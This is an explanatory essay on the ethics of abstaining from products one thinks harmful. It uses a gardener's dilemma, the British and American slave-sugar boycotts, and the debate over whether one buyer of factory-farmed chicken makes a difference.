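# Personal abstention from technologies one considers harmful: obligation, complicity and advocacy

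## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to answer it

Abstention means not using or buying something because one objects to it, whether or not anyone else stops. People have abstained from slave-grown sugar, factory-farmed meat, air travel, Facebook and, most recently, generative AI. When abstainers organise to make a company or a government change, their abstention becomes a boycott. Advocacy means trying to change what other people do, or the rules they live under, by argument, campaigning or politics. The ethics of abstention concerns whether a person who thinks a product is harmful has to give it up, whether giving it up is enough, and what the objection means for everybody else.

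A gardener works for a town's parks department. Every week from April to October, she sprays the paths with a weedkiller that the department buys in bulk. She has read, and believes, that the factory that makes it leaks solvent into the wells of a nearby village, that people there are falling ill, and that the company knows. Her manager would let her use a hoe instead, but hoeing is slow and she has a bad back. What should she do?

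### Four questions in one

Her problem runs together four questions:

1. Must she stop using the weedkiller?
2. Is stopping enough, or must she campaign against it?
3. Does her objection mean that other people must stop too?
4. May she press or compel them to stop?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Suppose she must stop. She may still have no duty to campaign, if she looks after a sick father in the evenings and several organisations are already pursuing the company. Suppose instead that she must campaign, because she once worked at the factory and has documents that nobody else has. It does not follow that a farmer two counties away must stop using the weedkiller. He may have no other way to save his crop, or he may never have heard about the wells. Universalizability, the principle that a moral judgment about one person holds for everyone in relevantly similar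 circumstances, extends a judgment about her only to people whose situation is like hers. Suppose a colleague is in exactly her situation, knows what she knows, and must stop. She can tell him so, but it does not follow that she may also shame him in front of the crew or get the department to discipline him, since there may be reason to leave the decision with him even if he makes it badly.

Advocacy or a ban can also be justified when personal abstention is not required. Someone could hold that the gardener may keep spraying provided she campaigns for the village. A legislature might have good grounds to ban a product that no individual had a duty to give up.

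### Reasons, obligations and going beyond them

Having a reason to do something is much weaker than having to do it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke. One has a reason to tell the joke because it is funny, and a reason to keep quiet because it will embarrass someone. One ought not to tell it if the embarrassment outweighs the fun, but may tell it or not if neither outweighs the other.

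A moral reason likewise counts for or against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. The villagers' illness gives the gardener a moral reason not to spray. Her bad back and the wheelchair users' need for clear paths are reasons to spray. The metaphor of weighing has limits. Some philosophers argue that reasons do not simply add up, that their weight varies with context, and that some pairs of reasons cannot be compared at all.

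An obligation is something a person must do, and failing to do it without an excuse is wrong. In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that a duty is something others may exact from a person as they would exact a debt. He contrasted duties with things that people admire others for doing, and perhaps despise them for not doing, but accept that nobody has to do. He also kept an older distinction between duties owed to a particular person at a particular time, such as repaying a debt, and duties such as charity, which let the giver choose the occasion and the recipient. If campaigning is like charity, the gardener may owe some of her time to some good cause without owing it to this one.

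An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) dates the modern discussion to J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". Philosophers had traditionally sorted acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the prohibited. Urmson objected that a soldier's act of throwing himself on a grenade to save others fits none of these. It is not obligatory, because nobody could have blamed him for staying where he was, but it is far better than a merely permitted act.

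Writers still disagree about where the category begins. Some definitions include small favours and acts of politeness, while others include only acts that involve real sacrifice or risk. Luther and Calvin rejected the category altogether because they held that no human being manages to do even what duty requires. The dispute matters for abstention because two people can agree that it would be good of the gardener not to use the sprayer and still disagree about whether using it is wrong.

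### Causing, contributing and complicity

How strong her reason is depends partly on how she is connected to the harm. If she sprays beside a pond on a windy day and the fish die, she has caused their deaths. If the spray from thousands of gardeners washes into a river and builds up until the fish die there, she has contributed, although her own share might have killed nothing. Cases like the river invite the inefficacy objection, which holds that one person's abstention changes nothing, so the harm cannot make it a requirement. In the case of the village wells, the company does wrong by poisoning them, and the gardener at most helps to keep it in business. If she shares responsibility for the poisoning as a result, she is complicit in it.

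In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that another person commits. People who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, they argue, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility for the outcome. A person whose involvement has no causal role is less than complicit, as may be true of someone who pardons a wrong that is wholly in the past. Complicity comes in degrees, which depend among other things on how close the contribution is to the wrong, how reversible it is and how often the person repeats it.

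Two managers who agree to hide the leak are principals by this definition. The purchasing officer who renews the department's contract each spring may be complicit, and the gardener, who uses what the officer buys, may be more distantly complicit. A pensioner who enjoys the tidy paths probably contributes nothing. It is hard to say what counts as a contribution, and theories of complicity differ on it. A review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this the key question for any study of the subject.

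Even a clear finding of complicity would not answer the gardener's first question. Lepora and Goodin hold in their earlier book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), that a complicit contribution is wrong in itself but might still be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good.

### What a group must do and what each member must do

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say what the claim that "we" must stop requires of any one of them. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, discusses a case in which fifteen children are playing on air mattresses when the wind turns and carries them out to sea. Three of the children have a parent on the beach, and there are no other adults. Each parent could swim out and bring back one child, or any two parents could drag a lifeboat into the water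 and pick up all fifteen.

Björnsson finds it natural to say that the three adults have an obligation to save all the children. No single adult has that obligation, since none could do it alone. It is tempting to suppose that each must at least help, but that depends on the other two:

| What the adults are willing to do | Who has an obligation to help save all fifteen |
|---|---|
| All three are ready to help | Nobody in particular, since any two will manage without the third |
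| All three would refuse | Nobody in particular, since no one can launch the boat alone |
| One is ready, two would refuse | Each of the two who would refuse, but not the willing one |

Despite all these changes, the three parents must still together save all the children. If each parent swims out for her own child and the other twelve drift away, Björnsson holds the three jointly to blame for a failure that is no individual parent's fault. This is collective responsibility, which falls on a group whether or not each member has done wrong.

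In *Group Duties* (2019), Collins denies that a loose group like this has duties of its own. Collins reserves such duties for "collectives", which are groups, such as a state or the parks department, whose decision-making procedure can take moral considerations into account. People who share a goal but have no such procedure, such as the company's opponents, form a "coalition". Any other collection of people or organisations, such as all the users of the weedkiller, is a "combination".

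The classification affects what the gardener has to do. If the department has a duty to change its supplier, she has a duty as an employee to work towards that within her role, perhaps by raising it with her manager. As one user among thousands, she has at most a duty to respond to what the other users do, with the aim of getting the harm stopped. Björnsson is more willing to attribute obligations to loose groups, but explains them by what is morally required of their members. Under either account, we can't work out what each member must do by dividing the group's task by the number of members.

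### Pressing and compelling other people

The gardener's fourth question is about power over others. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may rightfully exercise power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. If his conduct affects only himself, they may reason with him, persuade him or plead with him, but they may not force him or make him suffer for refusing. Mill counted pressure from public opinion as compulsion, along with legal penalties. A campaign to shame users of the weedkiller would therefore need the same kind of justification as a fine.

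Mill thought that harm to others is a reason for compulsion but not always a sufficient one, because people sometimes behave better when left to their own discretion, and enforcement sometimes does more damage than it prevents. In those cases, he wanted the person's own conscience to judge all the more strictly. But on this view the third and fourth questions are closer together than the example of the colleague suggested. If a duty is by definition something that others may exact, then saying that the colleague must stop implies that he could not complain if others made him stop, and the only question left is whether making him stop would be wise.

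Other philosophers separate the two questions more sharply by defending a right to do wrong, which is a right against interference when one violates one's own obligations. Jeremy Waldron argued for such rights, and Pomona College teaching notes on him distinguish the modest claim that they can exist from the stronger claim that they must, given what rights are. *Defending the right to do wrong* (2012) appeals to personal autonomy, arguing that people need some protected room to choose badly in order to run their own lives. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) contains a reply that the permissible options already differ enough, morally and in other ways, to give people significant choices.

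*Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (Wellman, 2021) takes the narrower position that individuals have a claim against interference when their acts are bad without being forbidden ("suberogatory"), but not when they violate other people's rights. Whether the gardener's colleague has this claim would then depend largely on whether spraying itself violates the villagers' rights or only gives remote support to a company that does.

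### If the objector is mistaken

So far we have assumed that the weedkiller factory is poisoning the wells, but the gardener only believes that it is. People who consider a technology harmful can be wrong about whether the harm occurs, how bad it is, or what causes it. If the villagers are ill because of an old tannery and the factory leaks nothing, must she still stop using the weedkiller?

Philosophers disagree about how to answer. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) describes a doctor whose evidence indicates that treatment A will cure a patient and treatment B will kill him, when in fact A will kill him and B will cure him. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore hold that the doctor ought to give B, because what a person ought to do depends on the facts. Perspectivists such as W. D. Ross hold that she ought to give A. Others say that both answers are correct in different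 senses, since she ought to give B relative to all the facts and A relative to her evidence. Similarly, the gardener would have no obligation to stop because of the wells relative to the facts, but she might have one relative to her evidence.

A case from Frank Jackson shows why the difference matters for decisions, and Kiesewetter considers it decisive against objectivism. A patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The only responsible choice is A, although she knows that either B or C would work better. The gardener would face a similar choice if she had two substitute weedkillers, one from a clean factory and one from a worse factory than the present one, and could not tell them apart. In that case, it may be right for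 her to use the hoe.

Objectivists reply that the doctor would deserve blame for giving anything but A, but that blame is a separate question from what she ought to do. If what a person ought to do depends on the evidence she has now, as perspectivists hold, it is unclear why she should look for more, or how a better-informed adviser could correct her. Kiesewetter tries to solve this problem by considering the time at which each "ought" applies.

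Evidence is also different from belief. Kiesewetter points out that if obligations depended on what a person believed, she could escape one by refusing to accept an inconvenient truth for which she had overwhelming evidence. A colleague who has the laboratory reports on the wells cannot escape an obligation by refusing to believe them.

In *Summa Theologiae*, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas asked separately whether a mistaken conscience binds and whether it excuses. He argued that it always binds, because the will aims at an act as reason presents it. A person who does what she believes is bad therefore wills something bad, even if the act is as innocent as picking up a leaf. Aquinas compared her to a Roman subject who believes that a governor's order comes from the emperor. If he scorns the order, he scorns the emperor, whoever gave it. By this reasoning, if the gardener is convinced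 that spraying is wrong and sprays anyway, she acts badly even if the wells are clean.

Whether the gardener is excused for following a mistaken conscience depends on how she came to be mistaken. For Aquinas, an error about the circumstances excuses a person unless she chose it or fell into it by neglecting what she had a duty to know. Ignorance of God's law does not excuse, so a man who thinks adultery is his duty is to blame, while a man who honestly mistakes another woman for his wife is not. The gardener's error would be about circumstances, so whether it excused her would depend on how carefully she had looked into the story. She could need the excuse, because someone may trip on a neglected path, and workers at a blameless factory may lose their jobs if her campaign succeeds.

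A careless objector now seems to do wrong whether she follows her conscience or defies it. *Aquinas on Wrong Judgments of Conscience* (Wu 2022) treats this dilemma as a challenge for any coherent theory of conscience. Aquinas denied that she is trapped, because she can overcome ignorance that comes from negligence, as the gardener can by finding out what is in the wells.

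## The boycott of slave-grown sugar, 1791 to the 1850s

In April 1791 the House of Commons heavily defeated William Wilberforce's bill to end the British slave trade. Wilberforce had the backing of a national committee founded four years earlier by Quakers, many of whom had opposed slavery for decades, and their allies. The committee had collected testimony, distributed pamphlets and organised petitions. In July William Fox, a Baptist printer, anonymously published a pamphlet suggesting that people could refuse to buy West Indian sugar and rum, whatever Parliament decided.

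Holcomb's *Moral Commerce*, a history of the boycotts that followed, cites an estimate of at least 250,000 copies of William Fox's pamphlet over 1791 and 1792, more than Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man*. The number of people who gave up sugar is less certain. Thomas Clarkson, who toured the country gathering evidence against the trade, estimated 300,000, and Holcomb's own figures reach about half a million. All of these figures are estimates, and Clarkson, as a campaigner, had a reason to favour a high one.

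### The consumer as employer, and the price of a life in sugar

Fox's first argument is that the slave dealer was in effect working for British households. Habit had turned sugar from a luxury into a necessity, and the money households spent on it paid for everything from the slave ship to the plantation. The American Quaker Elias Hicks made the same argument in 1814, in a passage quoted by O'Donnell (2009) in *There's Death in the Pot!*. Hicks called the dealer, the slaveholder and the slave driver "virtually the agents of the consumer", and said the consumer may be thought of as having hired them.

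If that is right, the buyer's position is worse than complicity, because someone who hires a killer has arranged the killing. But "virtually" is an important qualification. An employer gives instructions and can call off the job, whereas a family that stopped buying sugar could not make a single slave ship turn back. All the buyers together could have ended the trade by stopping, so the description fits the sugar-buying public better than it fits any one household. As with the three parents on the beach, this does not settle what each member of the group must do.

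Fox's second argument concerns each household's own share. He estimated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week would, by abstaining for 21 months, "prevent the slavery or murder of one fellow-creature". Twenty-one months is about 91 weeks, so this works out to one person for roughly 455 pounds of sugar. Fox also wrote that each pound contained two ounces of African flesh. At that rate, 455 pounds of sugar would contain about 57 pounds of flesh, so this lurid image may be roughly the same calculation in different units.

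The calculation is an early answer to the inefficacy objection, but it relies on three generous assumptions. The first is that each pound of sugar the family refuses reduces production by a full pound. In an ordinary market, lower demand brings down the price, and other people buy some of what the family left. If planters grow only half a pound less for each pound refused, the family must abstain for 42 months to save one person. Researchers now try to estimate this fraction for meat. The second assumption is that planters who grow less sugar buy fewer captives, though they might put the same people to work on another crop. The third is that the family replaces the sugar with something made without slave labour, since buying slave-grown coffee instead would support another plantation.

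Even then, a planter could not buy a 455th of a person, so most families' abstention would change nothing, but occasionally one family's would lead a planter to buy one captive fewer, or several. Fox's figure is therefore best read as an expected effect, which is the sum of the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability.

We can also apply the sum to the whole boycott. If Clarkson's 300,000 abstainers lived in families of five, and each family had been using five pounds of sugar a week, those 60,000 families would have prevented 60,000 enslavements or deaths over 21 months, or about 34,000 a year. That would have ended much of the British slave trade without legislation, but the trade continued until Parliament banned it in 1807.

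### Stolen goods

From the seventh edition on, the title of Fox's pamphlet referred to the "propriety of abstaining" from West Indian sugar instead of the "utility of refraining" from it. Holcomb takes this as a shift of emphasis from usefulness to morality.

Joseph Woods, a Quaker wool merchant, had already published an argument of the second kind in 1784. He wrote that no later purchase could turn the original wrong into a right, and that anyone who knowingly receives stolen goods is "equally culpable with the thief". By this argument, the buyer is culpable even if he is one customer among thousands and the thief would stay in business without him.

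The argument depends on what the buyer knows. A family became a knowing receiver only once it had learned how sugar was made, for instance by hearing Fox's pamphlet read aloud. If Woods was right, campaigners who spread the facts also created obligations that people had not had before, or at least took away their excuse.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a receiver can hand the watch back, while leaving sugar on the grocer's shelf returns nothing to the person who cut the cane. The word "equally" is also hard to accept, since most of us would think worse of the man who ran the plantation than of a widow who sweetened her tea. Lepora and Goodin's account allows for that difference because in it complicity comes in degrees.

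Critics at the time complained that the boycotters were inconsistent. One asked how people who thought eating sugar was eating human flesh could eat with silver forks, when slaves had produced the silver. Clarkson would not extend the boycott to cotton, because doing so "might take away the bread of a million of our fellow subjects". That was a reasonable position for someone who abstained in order to put pressure on Parliament, since boycotters can choose their target. It is much harder to defend for someone who abstained from sugar because it was stolen, as the cotton was stolen too.

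### What happened in 1792

Grocers reported that sugar sales had fallen by a third to a half within a few months, while sales of sugar from India rose more than tenfold. Rising prices probably contributed to the fall, along with conscience. Supplies were short, and in January 1792 there were sugar riots in Paris. A cartoon by James Gillray shows Queen Charlotte coaxing her daughters to drink their tea unsweetened because it will save money as well as help the slaves. Demand had risen elsewhere, so sugar that British families refused could be sold there.

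The boycott did not keep people from petitioning. Clarkson thought abstention might lead to more signatures. That spring Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with at least 390,000 names, and four in favour of it. This counts against the idea that sugar abstainers regarded their duty as done, though it does not prove that they signed in greater numbers than other people. The Commons then voted to end the trade, but the home secretary, Henry Dundas, had added the word "gradually", which delayed the end until 1796. The House of Lords insisted on its own hearings, which were still going on when Parliament adjourned. War with France followed in 1793. Clarkson and other leaders distanced themselves from the boycott, and by 1797 it was over.

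### Elizabeth Heyrick: abstaining instead of petitioning

The Act of 1807 ended the slave trade but left slavery in place in the colonies. In 1823 Parliament passed non-binding resolutions in favour of treating slaves better. Slaves in Demerara, in South America, heard a rumour that the king had freed them, and rose in rebellion. Colonial troops killed or wounded more than 255 of them. Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker convert from Leicester, responded with the pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*.

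The boycotters of 1791 had hoped to influence Parliament, but Heyrick had lost patience with it. She asked, "Why petition Parliament at all", when consumers could end slavery faster themselves? If enough people refused slave-grown sugar, she argued, slavery would become unprofitable. As Holcomb explains, Heyrick thought that planters would then do the right thing out of self-interest, even without a change of heart.

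Her plan needed many participants, and therefore a great deal of advocacy aimed at neighbours instead of politicians. Women formed at least 73 local antislavery associations between 1825 and 1833. The Birmingham women had called at 83 per cent of the town's households by 1828 and reached the rest the next year. In Birmingham and Dublin, women published the names of families who had given up slave-grown sugar. They also organised boycotts of grocers and confectioners who sold or used it. These boycotts went beyond abstaining and raise the separate question of when people may pressure others.

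On their rounds the women handed out cards with a new piece of arithmetic, according to which one slave fewer was required for every six families who used East India sugar. (Some households had sugar bowls labelled "East India Sugar not made by Slaves".) The card gave no weight of sugar, but we can compare it with Fox's sum by supposing that each family used his five pounds a week:

| | Fox, 1791 | The cards, 1820s |
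|---|---|---|
| Sugar that corresponds to one person | About 455 pounds in total | About 1,560 pounds a year |
| What the figure counts | People enslaved or killed to supply the sugar | Slaves needed to grow it |
| What six families achieve in ten years | About 34 people spared | One slave fewer required throughout |

The card's claim is far more modest, but it also has a gap. A slave whom the sugar market no longer "required" was still a slave, and his owner could sell him or set him to other work. The card's reasoning leads to anyone's freedom only if Heyrick was right that the whole business would eventually become unprofitable.

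Import duties made East India sugar, the substitute for West Indian sugar, too expensive for many poor families. Defenders of the West Indian planters also pointed out that there was slavery in India. Abolitionists could not deny this, but answered that Indian slavery was milder and had nothing to do with sugar. James Cropper, who led the campaign to equalise the duties, was also Liverpool's largest importer of Indian sugar, and his opponents used this against him.

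Holcomb finds no evidence that this second boycott affected the sugar market any more than the first had. But it did affect the antislavery movement. Followers of a woman who saw little point in petitioning gained influence in the national society that did the petitioning. The women's associations supplied more than a fifth of the society's income in 1829. The next year the Birmingham women resolved to withhold their contribution until the society removed the word "gradual" from its title, and it did so seven weeks later.

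### Free produce in America

American abstainers applied the stolen-goods argument to cotton, rice, coffee and indigo as well as sugar. They tried to buy these goods only from growers who paid their workers, and called such goods "free produce". Black abolitionists were prominent among the supporters, and some hoped that free-labour shops and farms would also give free black communities an economic footing.

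The movement formed a national body, the American Free Produce Association, in 1838. Its founders first met at Pennsylvania Hall in Philadelphia, and a mob burned the building down that evening. Lewis Gunn wrote the association's address to other abolitionists. Holcomb reports that he argued that buyers of slave produce sanction the plunder of the slaves and tempt others to commit it, which makes each buyer "virtually the plunderer". Gunn added that abolitionists who bought such goods weakened their own case against slavery.

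Avoiding the products of slavery was hard. In 1828, free-labour cotton from North Carolina sold for 19 to 21 cents a yard, well above the price of similar cloth made with slave labour. Lydia White, who kept a free-labour shop in Philadelphia, wrote to a customer that it was "truly mortifying" to have so little worth sending. Deborah Weston, visiting New Bedford in 1836, complained that she had to refuse "almost everything good" on principle, and consoled herself with the hope that she had embarrassed her hostess into changing.

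By Holcomb's figures, five or six thousand Americans tried to buy only free produce at the movement's height, though one of its newspapers claimed ten thousand among Quakers alone. The British boycotts of a single product had attracted hundreds of thousands of people. The association had 62,000 yards of cloth made in 1845, but two years later it recommended closing the business. In the 1850s the slave-grown cotton crop doubled from two million bales to four million.

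Some sympathisers thought the principle should extend beyond slave-made goods. William Goodell, a reforming editor, declined an invitation to the founding convention and asked whether the association would also discuss giving up the products of other kinds of oppression. He had cotton-mill workers in mind. If the wrong lies in taking people's labour without fair payment, it is not obvious why the objection should apply only to goods made by slave labour.

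### Did abstention help the cause or take its place?

Most American abolitionists did not practise free produce, and many thought it a distraction. In 1836 William Jay protested when the American Anti-Slavery Society passed a resolution supporting free produce. He argued that members could promote abstention at their own expense but had no right to use the society's meetings, newspapers and money for it. Theodore Weld, who had himself abstained for many years, called it a "collateral principle" that people would adopt on their own once they were committed to ending slavery. At the World Anti-Slavery Convention in London in 1840, delegates refused to endorse a resolution supporting the use of free produce "as far as practicable". James Birney told them that slave labour went into nearly all ordinary necessities. Another American said that the qualifying phrase was meaningless because people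 would disagree about what was practicable.

William Lloyd Garrison, the editor of the *Liberator* and the best-known American abolitionist, at first called free produce "the most comprehensive mode that can be adopted" to stop slavery's growth, though he did not want it to be the "sole weapon". By the mid-1830s he was withdrawing his support. Holcomb quotes two reasons. Garrison thought economic pressure would not work, because slaveholders cared less about profit than about "the possession of absolute power, unlimited sovereignty". He also thought abstainers could treat the trouble they took to find the right goods as a "pretext to do nothing more for the slave".

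In May 1840 he accepted a length of free-labour wool and planned to wear a suit of it in London, but by then he considered free produce "an extraneous issue". He later argued that nobody could avoid every slave-made product, and objected to making abstention a test of character, though he said he respected those who practised it. He could not stand Quakers who refused slave sugar while supporting a religious society that he thought proslavery, and wrote that they "strain at a gnat, and swallow a camel". In 1850 he accused the movement of giving "an inch the importance of a mile".

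Garrison also maintained that abolitionists had a special right to use slave-made goods, since they were the ones fighting for the slave. This is less strange than it sounds, because someone recovering stolen property for its owner is in a different position from someone who deals in it. But the slaves had not been asked, and abolitionists who ate the sugar were not returning it to them. The Free Produce Association asked in reply whether people who saw the injustice clearly could really use its fruits "more guiltlessly than they who are comparatively blind to its inherent sinfulness". If guilt depends on knowledge, as Woods supposed, abolitionists had less excuse than anybody for using slave-made goods.

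Supporters of free produce had other replies. Mary Grew, of the Philadelphia Female Anti-Slavery Society, warned that abolitionists who ignored the duty to abstain would be open to a charge of inconsistency and unfit to spread their principles. Her concern was what philosophers now call standing, the right to criticise someone, which a critic may lose by doing the same thing. Gerrit Smith, a New York abolitionist, thought that the self-denial of 100,000 people would do more to convince slaveholders than anything in print. On his view, abstention is itself a form of advocacy that is hard to fake. Smith's view also partly answers Garrison's point about power, because the abstainers' example is meant to affect the slaveholder's conscience as well as his income.

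Sarah Pugh, an officer of the association, gave a reason for abstaining that none of Garrison's criticisms address. Many years later, she told her niece that she could never know whether she had helped any particular slave, but "I had to live with my own conscience". She was appealing to integrity, the agreement between a person's convictions and actions. Integrity better explains why Pugh had to abstain than why Garrison did.

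Garrison's charge that abstention took the place of other work was partly true of the movement. Holcomb describes Quakers who valued free produce because it was quiet and kept them out of radical societies. For them it may well have replaced campaigning, although some might otherwise have done nothing. The charge does not fit Pugh, or Samuel Rhoads, a free-produce editor who also raised money for the Philadelphia committee that helped fugitive slaves. Nor does it fit Henry Highland Garnet, who had escaped from slavery as a boy and advocated both slave insurrection and free produce. Garnet toured Britain for the movement in 1850, and 26 free-produce societies had formed there by the following January.

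The objection that abstention took time is harder to dismiss. Samuel May, a Unitarian minister who had tried for years to avoid slave-made goods, compared using free produce as a main weapon to "bailing out the Atlantic with a spoon". Giving up sugar in 1791 took no time, but clothing a family in free-labour cotton in 1845 took a good deal, and the people most willing to do it were among those the campaign could least spare. Lucretia Mott, who practised free produce all the same, told its supporters in 1844 to treat it, in words Holcomb quotes, "as the beginning, rather than the fulfillment of their duty".

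### The Acts of 1807 and 1833

American supporters pointed to Britain as proof that abstention worked. One boycott had preceded the Act of 1807, which ended the slave trade, and another had preceded the Act of 1833, which ended slavery in most of the empire. But slave rebellions, mass petitions and decades of work in Parliament had also preceded these acts.

According to O'Donnell, most historians agree that ethical consumerism had little effect on the drive towards abolition. The case for an effect is weakest for 1807, since the first boycott had collapsed ten years earlier. Any contribution must have been indirect, perhaps through people who joined the cause because of the boycott and stayed. The timing fits 1833 better, and the Birmingham women did get the national society to change its stated aim, although male delegates from the provinces had probably been pressing for the same change.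 Holcomb credits the second boycott with helping to create "a cultural climate" that favoured abolition. That is plausible, but sugar sales figures could not confirm or refute it, and nobody can know how the 1820s would have gone without the canvassers.

In the 1840s, Quakers from the free-produce association in Philadelphia wrote to ask Clarkson, by then an old man, whether he had any information about how the first boycott had affected the abolition of the slave trade.

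## Factory-farmed meat: whether one buyer makes a difference

Philosophers have since studied the Quakers' question of whether refusing a product affects the trade behind it, most closely in the case of factory-farmed chicken. Factory farming, or intensive animal farming, produces meat, eggs and milk cheaply by confining very large numbers of animals and breeding them for high yields.

In the United States, a chicken bred for meat typically spends about 40 days on a farm before going to a processing plant, whose owners sell the carcass to a wholesaler. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) reports that American hatcheries hatched 8.32 billion of these birds in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017. It describes the average bird's short life as mostly suffering, and partly blames the methods that make each bird yield more meat. Many people who learn about these farms conclude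 that the farms should not exist. If a man who buys a chicken every Saturday comes to share that view, must he stop buying them?

### The inefficacy objection

The argument that he need not stop goes as follows:

1. The chickens' suffering gives him a reason not to buy a chicken only if his not buying it can be expected to reduce that suffering.
2. Companies decide how many chickens to raise by looking at thousands or millions of sales, so one purchase more or less will not change the number.
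3. His not buying a chicken therefore cannot be expected to reduce suffering.
4. So the chickens' suffering gives him no reason not to buy one.

This is stronger than the claim that he has no obligation. If the argument is sound, the suffering gives him no moral reason at all to stop buying meat, even if he likes lentils nearly as much. The same argument applies to every other customer, so nobody has a reason to stop, although they may all agree that it would be much better if everyone did.

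The objection is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, because the results are what seems wrong with buying the chicken. But most other moral theories also count an act's effects among the reasons for or against it. The objection has no force against someone who thinks eating animals is wrong in itself, however the animals lived.

### One chance in twenty-five

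Peter Singer and Alastair Norcross both replied that although most purchases change nothing, a few must change a great deal. Shelly Kagan worked the reply out at length. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who does not telephone the farm each time he sells a chicken. He waits until he has sold 25 and then orders another crate of 25. A customer who has no idea how many other people will buy that day has a 1 in 25 chance of making the difference between one crate and the next. If he does make the difference, 25 more birds will live and die on the farm:

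1/25 × 25 birds = 1 bird

The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised, the same as if the butcher had telephoned. Fox's calculation for sugar has the same form. Kagan does not claim to know the size of a real crate, but the size does not affect the result. If orders go out in lots of 144, the customer has a 1 in 144 chance of affecting 144 birds. Singer compared the certainty of saving ten chickens a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000, and held that a utilitarian should rank them equally.

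Whether a customer's purchase does any harm depends on how many people buy chickens that day, not on whether she is the 25th in the queue. If exactly 50 people buy, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer had any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy, one fewer customer would have made no difference, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates.

For a more realistic threshold, *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) starts from the average American chicken grower, who raises 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a company can make is to deliver one farm's chicks a day late, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting about 900 birds.

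### Slack in the supply chain

Kagan's calculation assumes that the buyer doesn't know how many other people will buy chickens. Suppose he knows that exactly 66 others will buy one today. The butcher will order two crates whether he sells 66 or 67, so the buyer knows that his purchase will do no harm. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist could then object to the purchase only for its possible influence on other people.

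This exception is narrower if the butcher carries unsold stock over to the next day. The 67th sale then brings his next order a little closer, and the caller would also have to know about the next day's customers. McMullen and Halteman use the same point to distinguish shopping from voting, since a candidate cannot save surplus votes for the next election.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that ordinary shoppers often know enough to be in much the same position as the man who got the call. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for years. Richard always prints 20,000, because they cost him almost nothing, and sells the leftovers to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

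One more sale could therefore lead to 5,000 more shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people bought one that month. The expected effect would be one shirt if the chance of that were 1 in 5,000, but the chance is much smaller. If Richard's sales follow a bell curve, with 95 per cent of months between 14,000 and 16,000, the chance is less than 1 in 10 billion, and the expected effect is less than a millionth of a shirt.

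Budolfson thinks the meat trade resembles Richard's business more than Kagan's butcher. Some meat always goes out of date at shops and wholesalers, which sell it for dog food or animal feed. This slack absorbs small changes in sales at each stage before they reach the farm. Farmers may also respond weakly to prices. American ranchers who lease grazing land from the government, for example, tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, because it rarely pays to hold a permit without using it fully.

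Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, accepts Budolfson's argument and adds that a company that sells 1,000 birds too few could advertise or look for customers elsewhere instead of raising 1,000 fewer. Tyson Foods produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 financial year. If it cut production only when a month's sales fell 5 per cent short, the threshold would be about 8 million birds, and one shopper would have almost no chance of triggering the cut. An executive at a large agricultural company told Nefsky that the gluten-free trend had caused only a "5% hit in the market" and had not led his company to produce less wheat.

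That is one conversation about a different product. Tyson's new customers may have switched from a rival, which then lost sales, or they may be eating more chicken because Tyson has cut its prices. Economists can estimate how much more chicken people eat when the price falls.

Waste probably does not protect farms from changes in demand either. Isaacs and colleagues compare a shop that orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell with one that always orders a thousand more and throws the surplus away. If expected sales fall by one, both shops order one fewer. Richard's case lacks this link between sales and production because he prints the same number of shirts over a very wide range of sales. McMullen and Halteman add that a customer who knows a buffer exists still does not know where he stands in relation to it. Voters have polls, but almost nobody knows how close the local supermarket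 is to changing its order.

*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) draws out another consequence of Budolfson's argument. If one person should not bother to abstain because sales will never get near a threshold, neither should a group too small to reach it. A thousand people who boycotted Richard's T-shirts would change nothing. This would largely remove the puzzle of why a group should prevent a harm when no member has a reason to help, because the group would have no reason to act either. Whether chicken is like that depends on what happens when many people buy less of it.

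### What economists estimate

When some people give up chicken, production falls by less than their share because, as with sugar, a lower price leads others to buy more. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much less in *Compassion, by the Pound*. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, gives these figures from a draft of the book:

| What someone gives up | Fall in total consumption | What other people consume instead |
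|---|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb | 0.44 lb |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb | 0.32 lb |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb | 0.31 lb |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb | 0.26 lb |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb | 0.24 lb |
| One egg | 0.91 egg | 0.09 egg |

These figures measure weight, not the number of animals. A steer yields hundreds of pounds of meat and a chicken only a few, so someone who replaces beef with chicken will probably increase the number of animals on farms.

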